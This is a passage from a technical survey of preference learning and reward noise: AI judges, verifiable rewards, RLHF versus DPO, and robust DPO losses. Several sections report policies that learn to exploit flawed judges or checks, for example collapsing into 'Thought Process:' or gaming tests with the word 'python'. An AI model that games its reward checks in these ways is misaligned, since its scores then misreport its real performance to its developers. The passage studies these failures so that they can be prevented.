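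A drop in the correlation between the reward model and the true reward didn't reliably predict a worse agent. On one task, a humanoid body performed almost as well as the expert despite a poorly correlated reward model, while a four-legged body did badly with an accurate one. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that noise on near-ties keeps the reward model from becoming overconfident about tiny differences.

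These results give reason to question using comparisons by default, but they don't establish how the feedback types rank for language models. The same noise setting may produce different error rates in ratings and demonstrations. The study also compares feedback item by item, without accounting for the time a person would need to provide each one. A description assigns a reward directly to one type of situation, while a rating gives a single number for up to 50 steps, so a description probably contains more information. People would struggle to provide 10,000 numerical scores of that kind, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect.

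### AI judges and written principles

An AI judge can replace human comparisons by applying a written principle, such as "prefer the answer that admits what it doesn't know". The judge reads the principle, the prompt and two responses, and picks the response that fits the principle better. People write the principles once, so human effort no longer grows with the number of comparisons. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, is the best-known method of this kind.

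At the prices Raghavendra and colleagues quoted, collecting 10,000 comparisons from GPT-4o and having people relabel 500 of them as a check would cost $346, compared with $6,700 for having people label all 10,000. GPT-4 has a high average rate of agreement with human judges on chat questions, but it may still make the same mistake repeatedly.

Adding more AI judges doesn't help much when they share their mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges are worth only about two independent votes. If each judge errs on 20% of pairs, the majority vote of nine independent judges would be wrong on about 2%. Two independent judges would be wrong on 20%, because a coin toss has to settle their disagreements. Under the standard formula for equally correlated votes, nine votes are equivalent to two independent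 ones when the correlation is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 independent votes.

Labelling more pairs does not remove an error that the judge makes consistently. If it prefers longer answers whenever the content is close, more labels teach the policy to write longer answers. A principle can cause the same problem even when the judge follows it correctly. For example, a rule that rewards citing sources may encourage invented ones. People who check the judge's labels should therefore report its error rate separately for cases such as pairs in which the worse answer is longer. If those pairs made up half the data, a judge that erred on 30% of them and 2% of the others would have an overall error rate of 16%, which would not reveal the bias.

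The danger is greater when a policy trains directly against the judge, because training can find answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted responses containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 81% of the time on average, compared with 67% for Qwen2.5-72B and 15% for GPT-4o. In one training run with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

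A judge can also become less accurate as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a judge without access to the right answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A test of the judge's accuracy before training may therefore no longer hold by the end.

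Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much a better AI judge improves training. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, replacing the usual tests with a judge that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with real tests raised the model's score from 0.487 to 0.900. A judge with 30 billion parameters produced 93% of that gain, for a score of 0.871, while one with 4 billion produced 53%, for a score of 0.704. These are the best scores from a single run per judge, and correctness was determined by running the tests, not by human preference.

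The cheapest option is to have the policy judge its own answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested two such rewards. Majority voting rewards an answer for matching the model's most common answer to the same question, and self-certainty rewards confidence. Majority voting helped only models with specialised mathematical training. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Long training runs seem to need an outside source of correctness, such as an answer key or a panel of people.

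### What automatic checks save and what they get wrong

When an answer key or a set of tests exists, a program can judge any number of responses without further human labels. Most of the recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model generates a group of responses to one prompt and the program gives each a reward of 0 or 1. Each response's training signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the group provides no training signal.

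Training on very few problems can improve a model substantially. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight mathematics problems and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, by about 30 points. Training on 2,048 problems would have done no better on average at the step where learning from the eight levelled off. Llama 3.2 3B gained 11 points from eight problems and needed at least 512 to improve meaningfully beyond that. Both results required more than eight labelled answers, though, because Rahman and colleagues selected problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts, which takes an answer key for every candidate problem.

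A check can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative rejects a correct response, with probability $\rho^-$, and a false positive accepts a wrong one, with probability $\rho^+$. If these errors are random, the average reward for a correct response exceeds the average for a wrong one by

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

When the two error rates are equal, $J$ is the same factor as before, $1-2\varepsilon$. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. $J$ is therefore 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. By the reasoning behind the $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule, the judge would need roughly three times as many verdicts as the checker to provide the same information.

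Checkers that compare answers with a reference err mostly by rejecting correct answers because of their format. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of rewritten answers that were exactly equivalent to the reference. Tests of programs tend instead to accept wrong answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. Formatting problems are usually easy to fix once someone reads a sample of the rejected answers, while closing gaps in a test suite requires writing more tests.

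### Experiments that corrupt the reward

Several teams have deliberately corrupted such rewards, and their papers' titles suggest opposite conclusions. Plesner and colleagues trained on 374 Python problems with three tests each and flipped verdicts at random, either for a whole group of responses or for each response separately. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions.

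Other teams put wrong answers into the answer key instead. Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 90% of the answers with the model's own most common mistake. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained on wrong answers that a Qwen model had produced. To study real human mistakes, they also checked 600 random items from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions.

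| Study | Model and task | Corruption | Result compared with clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Whole groups flipped, 20% and 30% | Less than 1 point lower; 2 points lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Single responses flipped, 10% | Nearly 4 points lower |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 40% of questions flipped | 72.0% instead of 75.9% |
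| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen, mathematics and science | Wrong answers in the key | Gains persist up to 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Llama, mathematics and science | Wrong answers in the key | Clearly worse from 50% |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Wrong answers in the key, 10% and 100% | 1.5 and 9.8 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Five large models, database queries | Real human errors, 62% | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |

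At similar noise rates, the papers' results for mathematics conflict less than their titles suggest. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by almost 4 points when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and by a little over 3 points when Zhu and Kang tested noise-tolerant training algorithms with half the answers wrong. The estimates for low noise rates are also less precise than they look. At a noise rate of 20%, Plesner and colleagues' 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, for a fixed set of 90 test problems. The papers disagree more about rewards that are entirely wrong or random.

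### Why the findings conflict

Shao and colleagues reported that training a Qwen model only on wrong answers brought it within 5 points of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the answers labelled wrong and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers, had GPT-5 judge the remaining cases, checked samples by hand and removed 16.4% of the data. Trained on the rest, which were actually wrong, the model scored 9 points below clean training.

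It still did better than the original model, but so did a model that Zhu and Kang rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. Part of any gain comes from learning the format, which a model can do even with a useless answer key. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an early version of OLMo-2 went from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% accuracy after training with rewards decided by coin toss, on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem followed by random tokens. Because beating the original model proves little, researchers should compare a noisy reward with both a clean reward and a format-only reward.

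Some of the surprising gains may also come from test problems that the model has already seen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5-Math developers acknowledged possible contamination from the MATH dataset. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorised answers. Memorisation can't explain the harm that Zhu and Kang found, because training with wrong answers also lowered scores on competitions held after the model's release.

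Tolerance for wrong labels also depends on the starting model. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Qwen tolerated 40% flips, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama fitted wrong answers almost as quickly as correct ones and often gave reasoning that didn't support its answer. They then trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After both steps, it improved even with 70% of the answers wrong, a noise rate at which worked solutions alone weren't enough. Noise tolerance measured on Qwen and mathematics is therefore weak evidence about other models or subjects.

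The effect of errors also depends on how they are spread. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, so over ten passes at a 20% flip rate, a problem has a 97% chance of getting the right verdict at least six times. A wrong answer in the key gives the wrong verdict every time. Flipping a whole group is also milder than flipping single responses. If all eight responses in a group are correct, flipping the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from it. Flipping just one gives a correct response a strong penalty, and at a 10% flip rate, at least one response is flipped in 57% of such groups.

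*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) adds that training can reinforce a wrong answer in the key only if the policy produces that answer. Otherwise, every response gets zero reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. This helps explain why a model's own mistakes are such harmful labels. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong key than on the correct one. The distinction doesn't predict their other finding, that using random numbers as answers pushed the model well below its starting level, perhaps because the rare matches rewarded guessing.

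False positives do more damage than false negatives, even when $J$ is the same. Suppose that 10% of a policy's responses are correct. A check that rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.9, and every response it rewards is correct. A check that accepts all correct responses and 10% of wrong ones also has a $J$ of 0.9, but 47% of the responses it rewards are wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) flipped test verdicts while training a small Qwen model to program. The model reached 20.8% with clean verdicts, according to Gupta and Joshi. With $J$ at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

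The gap widens when the policy can learn to trigger the false positives. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the check accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. But in another study they cite, incomplete program tests inflated the training reward by 8 points without changing performance on new problems.

Changing the training algorithm has helped less consistently than fixing the data. *VIMPO* (2026) reports a smaller drop in performance than GRPO's when 25% of rewards are flipped. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, report improvements with both simulated and real checker errors after correcting the reward using estimates of the error rates $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$. Zhu and Kang gave one of these corrections the true error rates and found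 no consistent gain when the errors were in the answer key. The correction assumes random errors, but a wrong answer in the key produces the same error each time. Developers should therefore have someone read a sample of accepted and rejected responses before training, and again as the policy improves, to find errors that the policy could learn to exploit.

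## Training a reward model first or training the policy directly

Programs can't check the answers to most requests, so a developer with human comparisons usually has to choose between two-stage RLHF, which trains a reward model first, and DPO, which trains the policy directly. Both methods use the same labels and logistic loss, but one can need more comparisons than the other because a reward and a policy are not equally hard to learn.

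### What DPO has to learn besides the reward

Shi and colleagues point out that, in the simplest theoretical setting, training a reward model first and training the policy directly require the same number of comparisons. In this setting, the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the whole response, and the policy adjusts the reference model's probabilities using a weighted sum of the same features. The reward model and the policy then have the same best weights.

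Real language models choose one token at a time, which changes the policy's task. Suppose a response is two words long and earns one point if the second word is right, whatever the first word is. The reference model gets the second word right 90% of the time after opening with A, but only 10% of the time after opening with B. A reward model can ignore the opening word, but the best policy must take it into account because opening with A makes a right answer more likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 9.

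In general, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each token $y_t$ by $\exp(q^\star/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to one. The number $q^\star$ is the token's value, worked out backwards from the end of the response:

$$q^\star(y_t)=\begin{cases} r^\star(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ ends the response}\\[4pt] \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(q^\star(s)/\beta\big)\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

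Here $r^\star$ is the true reward and $s$ is the next token, drawn from the reference model. A reward model has to learn only $r^\star$, while a DPO policy has to learn $q^\star$, which depends on both what people like and what the reference model is likely to generate next.

The mixing makes DPO need more data when the reward is simple. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. The first token's value also depends on how the reference model continues, which can involve all $d$ features. They measured the average squared error in the predicted score gaps over $n$ comparisons. This error is of order $d/n$ for DPO and of order $k\log d/n$ for a reward model fitted by searching for the best set of $k$ features.

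With 10,000 features of which 50 matter, $k\log d$ is about 460. If we ignore constants, DPO would therefore need about 22 times as many comparisons to reach the same error. Real rewards are probably less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Yao and colleagues that an effective reward model built on frozen features can rely on 4.2% to 7.5% of them. If 420 to 750 of the 10,000 features mattered, DPO would need only 1.4 to 2.6 times as many comparisons.

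Even this smaller advantage depends on fitting the reward model by searching through sets of features, which is infeasible with thousands of features. The practical alternative penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, but its guaranteed error is only of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO can't have an error below order $d/n$ requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^2$, or 100 million comparisons in this example. With that many comparisons and 50 relevant features, the practical method's guaranteed error is about 0.002, while DPO's is 0.0001. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a reward model anyone could train at this scale would need less data than DPO, and standard reward-model training doesn't search for sparse weights at all.

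The theorem also covers only two-token responses and assumes the reward weights for the second token are known. Shi and colleagues argue that the same distortion affects longer responses, but they acknowledge that their estimators are tailored to the task. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) raises a similar objection to a theoretical comparison of RLHF and DPO, noting that the comparison requires nonstandard reward models and an estimation method designed for one particular true reward.

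### Accuracy on clean labels

Experiments give better evidence that reward models need less data. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on 5,000 question-and-answer examples. They then trained two versions of it on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which answer is better and which is safer. They trained one version with DPO and made the other a reward model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score.

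A DPO policy also scores responses implicitly, through $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so we can compare how accurately it and an explicit reward model rank responses. The explicit reward model was more accurate when comparisons were scarce, for both kinds of label. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data, so the difference lay in how well they generalised. The experiment used three random seeds and one small, old model. Both versions used the same training settings, which were only lightly tuned and may have suited one version better.

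Larger models show the same pattern. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tested models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on a range of datasets and found that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model. Shi and colleagues cite a similar result by Razin and colleagues with Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

The cause is less certain. One popular explanation is that judging an answer is easier than writing one, so a model that only judges has less to learn. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* accepts that this may explain why RLHF and DPO produce policies of different quality, but finds that it doesn't explain why explicit and implicit reward models differ in accuracy. Having to learn token values may still be a cause, but the accuracy experiments don't isolate it.

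A more accurate reward model helps only if reinforcement learning turns its scores into a better policy. Shi and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that compared the final policies. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison and colleagues, found that PPO could beat DPO on Tülu 2 models when the reward model was good. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Xu and colleagues, found that RLHF was stronger on Llama models when it had a perfect reward signal. That result shows what reinforcement learning can do with good scores, but it doesn't show how many labels the method saves, because a perfect signal contains more information than any finite set of comparisons.

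### When DPO does better

Two-stage RLHF can lose information in the reward model. If that model is too small or too restricted to represent what people want, the policy inherits its mistakes, and extra comparisons don't remove them. DPO avoids this problem but needs a policy flexible enough to represent the best behaviour. Shi and colleagues worked out which method does better with unlimited comparisons:

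| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best behaviour? | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Depends on the task and the models |

When the reward model and the policy are too restricted in exactly the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO still perform equally well. DPO can then do better than RLHF if it keeps collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses, because this directs the policy's limited capacity to the responses it actually produces. But when only the policy is too restricted, RLHF still does better on some tasks, even if DPO collects these comparisons.

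InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. The token-value argument helps explain why such a small reward model can be good enough, since its target is simpler than the policy's. However, it may miss distinctions that the larger model could have learned from the same labels.

Shi and colleagues tested these cases by restricting parts of GPT-2 Large and using another scoring model as the ground truth. RLHF did better when the first half of the policy's layers was frozen and the reward model was perfect. DPO did better when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model could adjust only its last block and output layer. But DPO had another advantage in the second comparison, because it received exact preference probabilities from the true scoring model on its newest responses, while the reward model learned from a fixed dataset. The result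 therefore shows that a poor reward model limits RLHF, but not that DPO would do better with the same labels.

Shi and colleagues interpret an early success of DPO in the same way. DPO beat PPO in an experiment in the original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues, but the reward model there also came from GPT-2 Large and had only three passes of training, which Shi and colleagues consider relatively weak.

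Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the methods with limited data. They measured how much true reward each policy loses relative to the best possible one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reward depends on $d_R$ features and the policy on $d_P$, the part of the loss that comes from having too few comparisons is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for RLHF}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO.}$$

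DPO's loss starts out larger than RLHF's but falls faster as the number of comparisons, $n$, grows. If both depend on $d$ features, the losses are equal at $n=d/\beta^2$, ignoring constants. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is 100 comparisons per feature. If the policy needs ten times as many features as the reward, DPO needs 100 times as many comparisons to match RLHF. Nika and colleagues think that language models are usually trained with fewer comparisons than features, which favours RLHF.

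DPO's eventual lead is less useful than the formulas suggest. With a fixed $\beta$, both methods also lose some reward because the penalty keeps them near the reference model, and more data doesn't reduce that loss. A developer can lower $\beta$ as the dataset grows, but even with the best choice for DPO, which is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, its loss falls only like $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. Both methods then improve at the same rate as data is added, and their losses differ only through the number of features.

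The case for DPO is clearer when the reward model can't represent the true reward. If even the best available reward model is off by as much as 0.1 on some responses, Nika and colleagues' bound on RLHF's loss stays above 0.2 no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. DPO's bound keeps falling as $n$ grows if $\beta$ is lowered at the same time, provided the policy can represent the best behaviour. A developer can check for this problem by training a larger reward model on the same comparisons. If it is clearly more accurate on held-out pairs, the smaller model fails to capture information that DPO might use.

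### Comparing responses from the current policy

So far, DPO has mostly meant training on a fixed dataset. The source of the responses can matter as much as the choice of loss. Suppose the starting model gives an excellent kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts. Almost none of its pairs will include such an answer, so the labels provide little information about how good it is. If the first round of training makes such answers appear once in ten attempts, pairs sampled from the updated model will include many of them. Coverage is the technical term for how well the sampled responses represent the behaviour that training is meant to produce.

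Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, worked out how much this saves when the policy is linear in its features. They describe coverage by a number $C$. If $C$ is 1,000, some combination of features varies 1,000 times as much in the target policy's responses as in the sampled ones, measured by variance. To learn the policy's weights to within an error $e$, ordinary DPO needs on the order of $C/e^2$ comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO, which collects new pairs from the current policy in each round, needs on the order of

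$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{e^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{e}\right)$$

where $R$ is a limit on the size of the weights. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $e=0.1$, that is about 3,900 comparisons instead of 100,000, ignoring constants.

On-policy DPO needs fewer comparisons because it needs a large number for coverage only while the policy is still far from its target. Once the policy gets close, its own responses are informative, and reaching a given precision takes no more comparisons than it would with good coverage from the start. The first batch still has to contain on the order of $C$ comparisons, so the guarantee doesn't apply when a small set of comparisons is split into many tiny rounds. Under a further assumption about how coverage improves, Kim and colleagues recommend large batches at the beginning and end, with smaller ones in between.

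They also tested on-policy DPO on Reddit summaries, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and labels from a larger reward model. On-policy DPO collected new pairs in each of five rounds, while ordinary DPO made five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version improved substantially, but ordinary DPO levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

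The general chat experiment started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used another reward model as the labeller. The starting model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length, was 32.0%. Ordinary DPO raised it to 41.3% after three passes over one set of pairs. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its first, second and third rounds, so it trailed ordinary DPO until it received a second set of labels. On-policy DPO used more labels for a similar amount of training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its final 4-point lead came from fresh responses and how much from the extra labels.

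Having people label new pairs in every round is slow and expensive. A developer can instead train a reward model once on human comparisons and use it to label the new pairs, as in these experiments. This combines the reward model's accuracy with DPO's simpler training. Ordinary RLHF has a similar advantage over DPO on a fixed dataset, because its policy generates new responses throughout reinforcement learning without needing a human label for each.

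A reward model can also give the policy the size of the score gap between two responses, instead of just the winner. This removes the randomness of Bradley–Terry labels, and Kim and colleagues proved that the policy's error can then fall like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of scored pairs, $n$, grows. In the chat experiment, a method that trained on the preference probabilities implied by these gaps reached 44.0% with fresh responses and 36.5% with a fixed set. The policy's error still can't fall below the reward model's error, however many pairs the reward model scores.

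### Pretraining on public votes

A developer can also train a separate reward model on judgements other people have already made before buying any labels. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called this preference-model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They built millions of pairs from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits reverted as suspected vandalism. After training on these pairs, the model learned from a much smaller set of comparisons for the target task.

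Askell and colleagues tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on summaries, commonsense completions and five sets of ethical questions. With 500 pairs for the final task, pretraining improved average accuracy significantly for models above about a billion parameters but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, though less. If public votes replace some of the paid labels, they should help most when paid labels are scarce, which matches these results.

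The benefit depended on the format of the public data. The best results came from splitting each pair of answers into two comparisons. The first taught the model to prefer the answer with more votes when it was tagged "good" over the same answer tagged "bad", and the second taught the reverse for the answer with fewer votes. This was about 5% better than training on the original ranking when the model was then trained on 500 pairs from the new task, and 2% better with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that a detailed ranking by popularity conflicts with the new task's ranking, so the model has to unlearn it.

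Public votes are riskier to use with DPO, because training the policy on Reddit votes changes what it writes, whereas a reward model produces no text. The experiment measured only how accurately the models judged answers, and most of its tasks weren't comparisons of chat responses. Current language models have had far more varied training than those in the experiment, so a developer would need to test on a few hundred labelled pairs whether the extra stage of training on votes still helps.

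### Wrong labels and over-optimisation

The evidence so far comes mostly from labels that nobody deliberately flipped. With either method, correct labels on hundreds of similar pairs can outweigh a random error on one, since DPO uses the same loss as reward model training. Reward models may also cope better with flipped labels than DPO, because they have less to learn and therefore more labels for each thing they learn.

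If the sparse example held for real models, randomly flipping 20% of the labels would multiply both methods' data needs by about 2.8. The reward model would need about 1,280 comparisons instead of 460, an increase of about 820, and DPO would need about 27,800 instead of 10,000, an increase of about 17,800. This is an extrapolation, because Shi and colleagues didn't study flipped labels.

The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation is training that raises the measured score but makes responses worse.

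Averaging protects common kinds of response from wrong labels much better than it protects rare kinds. Suppose the reference model writes some odd kind of answer once in 10,000 responses. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons has 20,000 responses, so it will include about two such answers. At a 20% flip rate, there is a 36% chance that at least one of their two labels is wrong, and there are no similar pairs to outweigh it.

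Suppose the reward model overrates this kind of answer by one point and scores all other answers equally. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy for those scores multiplies the odds of such an answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Answers that appeared once in 10,000 responses would then make up 69% of them. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the multiplier is only 148, and they would make up 1.5%. The mistake would barely change the reward model's average accuracy, so a test on ordinary held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal it.

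Kim and colleagues describe how developers can weaken this protection by accident. Some multi-round methods penalise each new policy for moving away from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference model. After $K$ rounds, this has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $K$, so two rounds at 0.2 allow as much movement as one at 0.1. In their chat experiment, one such method, REBEL, rose to a 43.8% win rate in the third round and fell to 42.9% in the fifth. A version that subtracted the reward already learned in earlier rounds was still improving in the fifth, at 44.1%. The differences are small, but the decline fits their prediction that the policy gradually collapses onto the highest-scoring responses.

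Reward errors also affect DPO's behaviour directly, because its policy is the best one for its own implicit reward. A flipped label on a rare answer can make that answer more common. Xu and colleagues also found that DPO may favour responses unlike any in its dataset. But DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't search for such responses, while reinforcement learning samples new ones throughout training and reinforces whatever scores well. The two arguments support opposite conclusions, and only training both pipelines on the same flipped labels can show which effect is larger.

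A developer who chooses RLHF can limit the danger by having people compare the policy's newest responses during training and adding those labels to the reward model's data. By then the odd answer is no longer rare, so labels on it are easy to collect. Suppose careful annotators would prefer an ordinary answer to it 75% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped, they would appear to do so 65% of the time, which is about three standard errors from an even split after 100 comparisons. New labels correct an error caused by random flips, but they would reinforce it if the annotators shared a mistaken preference for that kind of answer.

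## Loss functions and data cleaning that allow for wrong labels

The logistic loss used to train reward models and in DPO gives wrong labels more weight as the model improves. A developer who suspects some labels are wrong can change the loss, clean the data, or do both.

Let $h=\beta m$ be the scaled margin. DPO's gradient gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(-h)$. Suppose a policy has learned to favour the better response in a group of pairs by a scaled margin of 3. A correctly labelled pair then has $h=3$ and a weight of 0.05, while a flipped one has $h=-3$ and a weight of 0.95. One flipped pair therefore affects the gradient as much as about 20 correct ones. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the average push on the margin is $0.8\times0.05-0.2\times0.95=-0.15$, so training shrinks the margin until it settles at $\ln4$, or about 1.39.

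### Conservative DPO and robust DPO

Conservative DPO treats every label as if it had a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The general technique is known as label smoothing. The loss mixes the DPO loss for the label as given with the DPO loss for the reversed label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(h)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-h)$$

Label smoothing changes the gradient weight to $\sigma(-h)-\varepsilon$, where $h$ is the margin. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the flipped pair has a weight of 0.75 and the correct pair a weight of −0.15. The weight reaches zero at $h=\ln4\approx1.39$ and is negative above that, which reduces the margin. A pair that appears only once therefore can't raise its own margin beyond 1.39. Plain DPO would keep increasing it, so smoothing limits the damage when a network memorises a flipped label.

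Smoothing doesn't undo the flips, however. If careful annotators would all choose the same response and 20% of labels are flipped, DPO learns an 80% preference for it. Conservative DPO lowers that further, to $0.6\times0.8+0.2=68\%$, which is a scaled margin of 0.75.

The robust DPO loss that Chowdhury and colleagues designed subtracts the reversed label's loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(h)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

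The loss has a gradient weight of $\sigma(-h)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which is 1.29 for the flipped pair and 0.38 for the correct one. Both weights are larger than in DPO, and Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the loss therefore pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction on flipped pairs. But correct pairs outnumber flipped ones by four to one, so the average push is $0.8\times0.38-0.2\times1.29$, or 0.05, exactly what DPO would give if every label were correct. The loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips at a known rate equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

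Their theorem turns this into a guarantee for policies that are linear in $d$ features. If the data vary in every feature, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned weights $\hat\theta$ differ from the best weights $\theta^*$ by at most

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|\le\frac{C}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and the distance on the left weights each feature by how much it varies between the paired responses. The number $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible margins. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.045 at 3, so allowing margins up to 3 makes the guarantee about 5.5 times weaker. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink with more data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real language model will converge on the right policy.

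The proof also assumes that the model's weights are bounded, which matters in practice. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ the gradient weight never drops below a third, so training keeps raising the margin of a pair that appears only once, and the pair's loss falls without limit. A network that can memorise single labels therefore reduces its loss more by memorising a flipped one than it would under DPO. The loss is also noisier. At a scaled margin of 3, random flips give a pair's loss a standard deviation of 2 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and 7.3 when it is 0.4. Training with robust DPO should therefore stop early, when accuracy on held-out pairs peaks.

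### What happens when ε is wrong

Suppose 90% of careful annotators would choose the first response and 20% of labels are flipped, so that 74% of the recorded labels favour it. With unlimited data, robust DPO converges to a preference of $(0.74-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for the first response, where $\varepsilon$ is the developer's guess of the fraction of labels flipped.

| Guess for ε | Preference that training settles on |
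|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 74% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% (correct) | 90% |
| 30% | 110%, which is impossible, so the margin grows without limit |

A cautious developer should err towards a low guess for $\varepsilon$, because guessing too low leaves part of the error in place, while guessing too high removes the point at which training would stop. In this example, a guess of 10% still removes more than a third of the error, so *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is too harsh in objecting that robust DPO tolerates noise only when $\varepsilon$ exactly matches the true rate.

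Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed error rates from 10% to 40% on Anthropic's dialogues and got the best accuracy on held-out pairs with 10%, well below the published estimate that 25–30% of the dataset's labels are wrong. Possible reasons for the gap are the asymmetry in the table and errors that aren't random. Tuning the assumed rate this way doesn't require clean test labels, because random flips, on average, shrink the differences in measured accuracy between settings without changing their order.

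### Whether IPO limits the influence of a bad pair

IPO's squared loss sets a target of 1/2 for the scaled margin:

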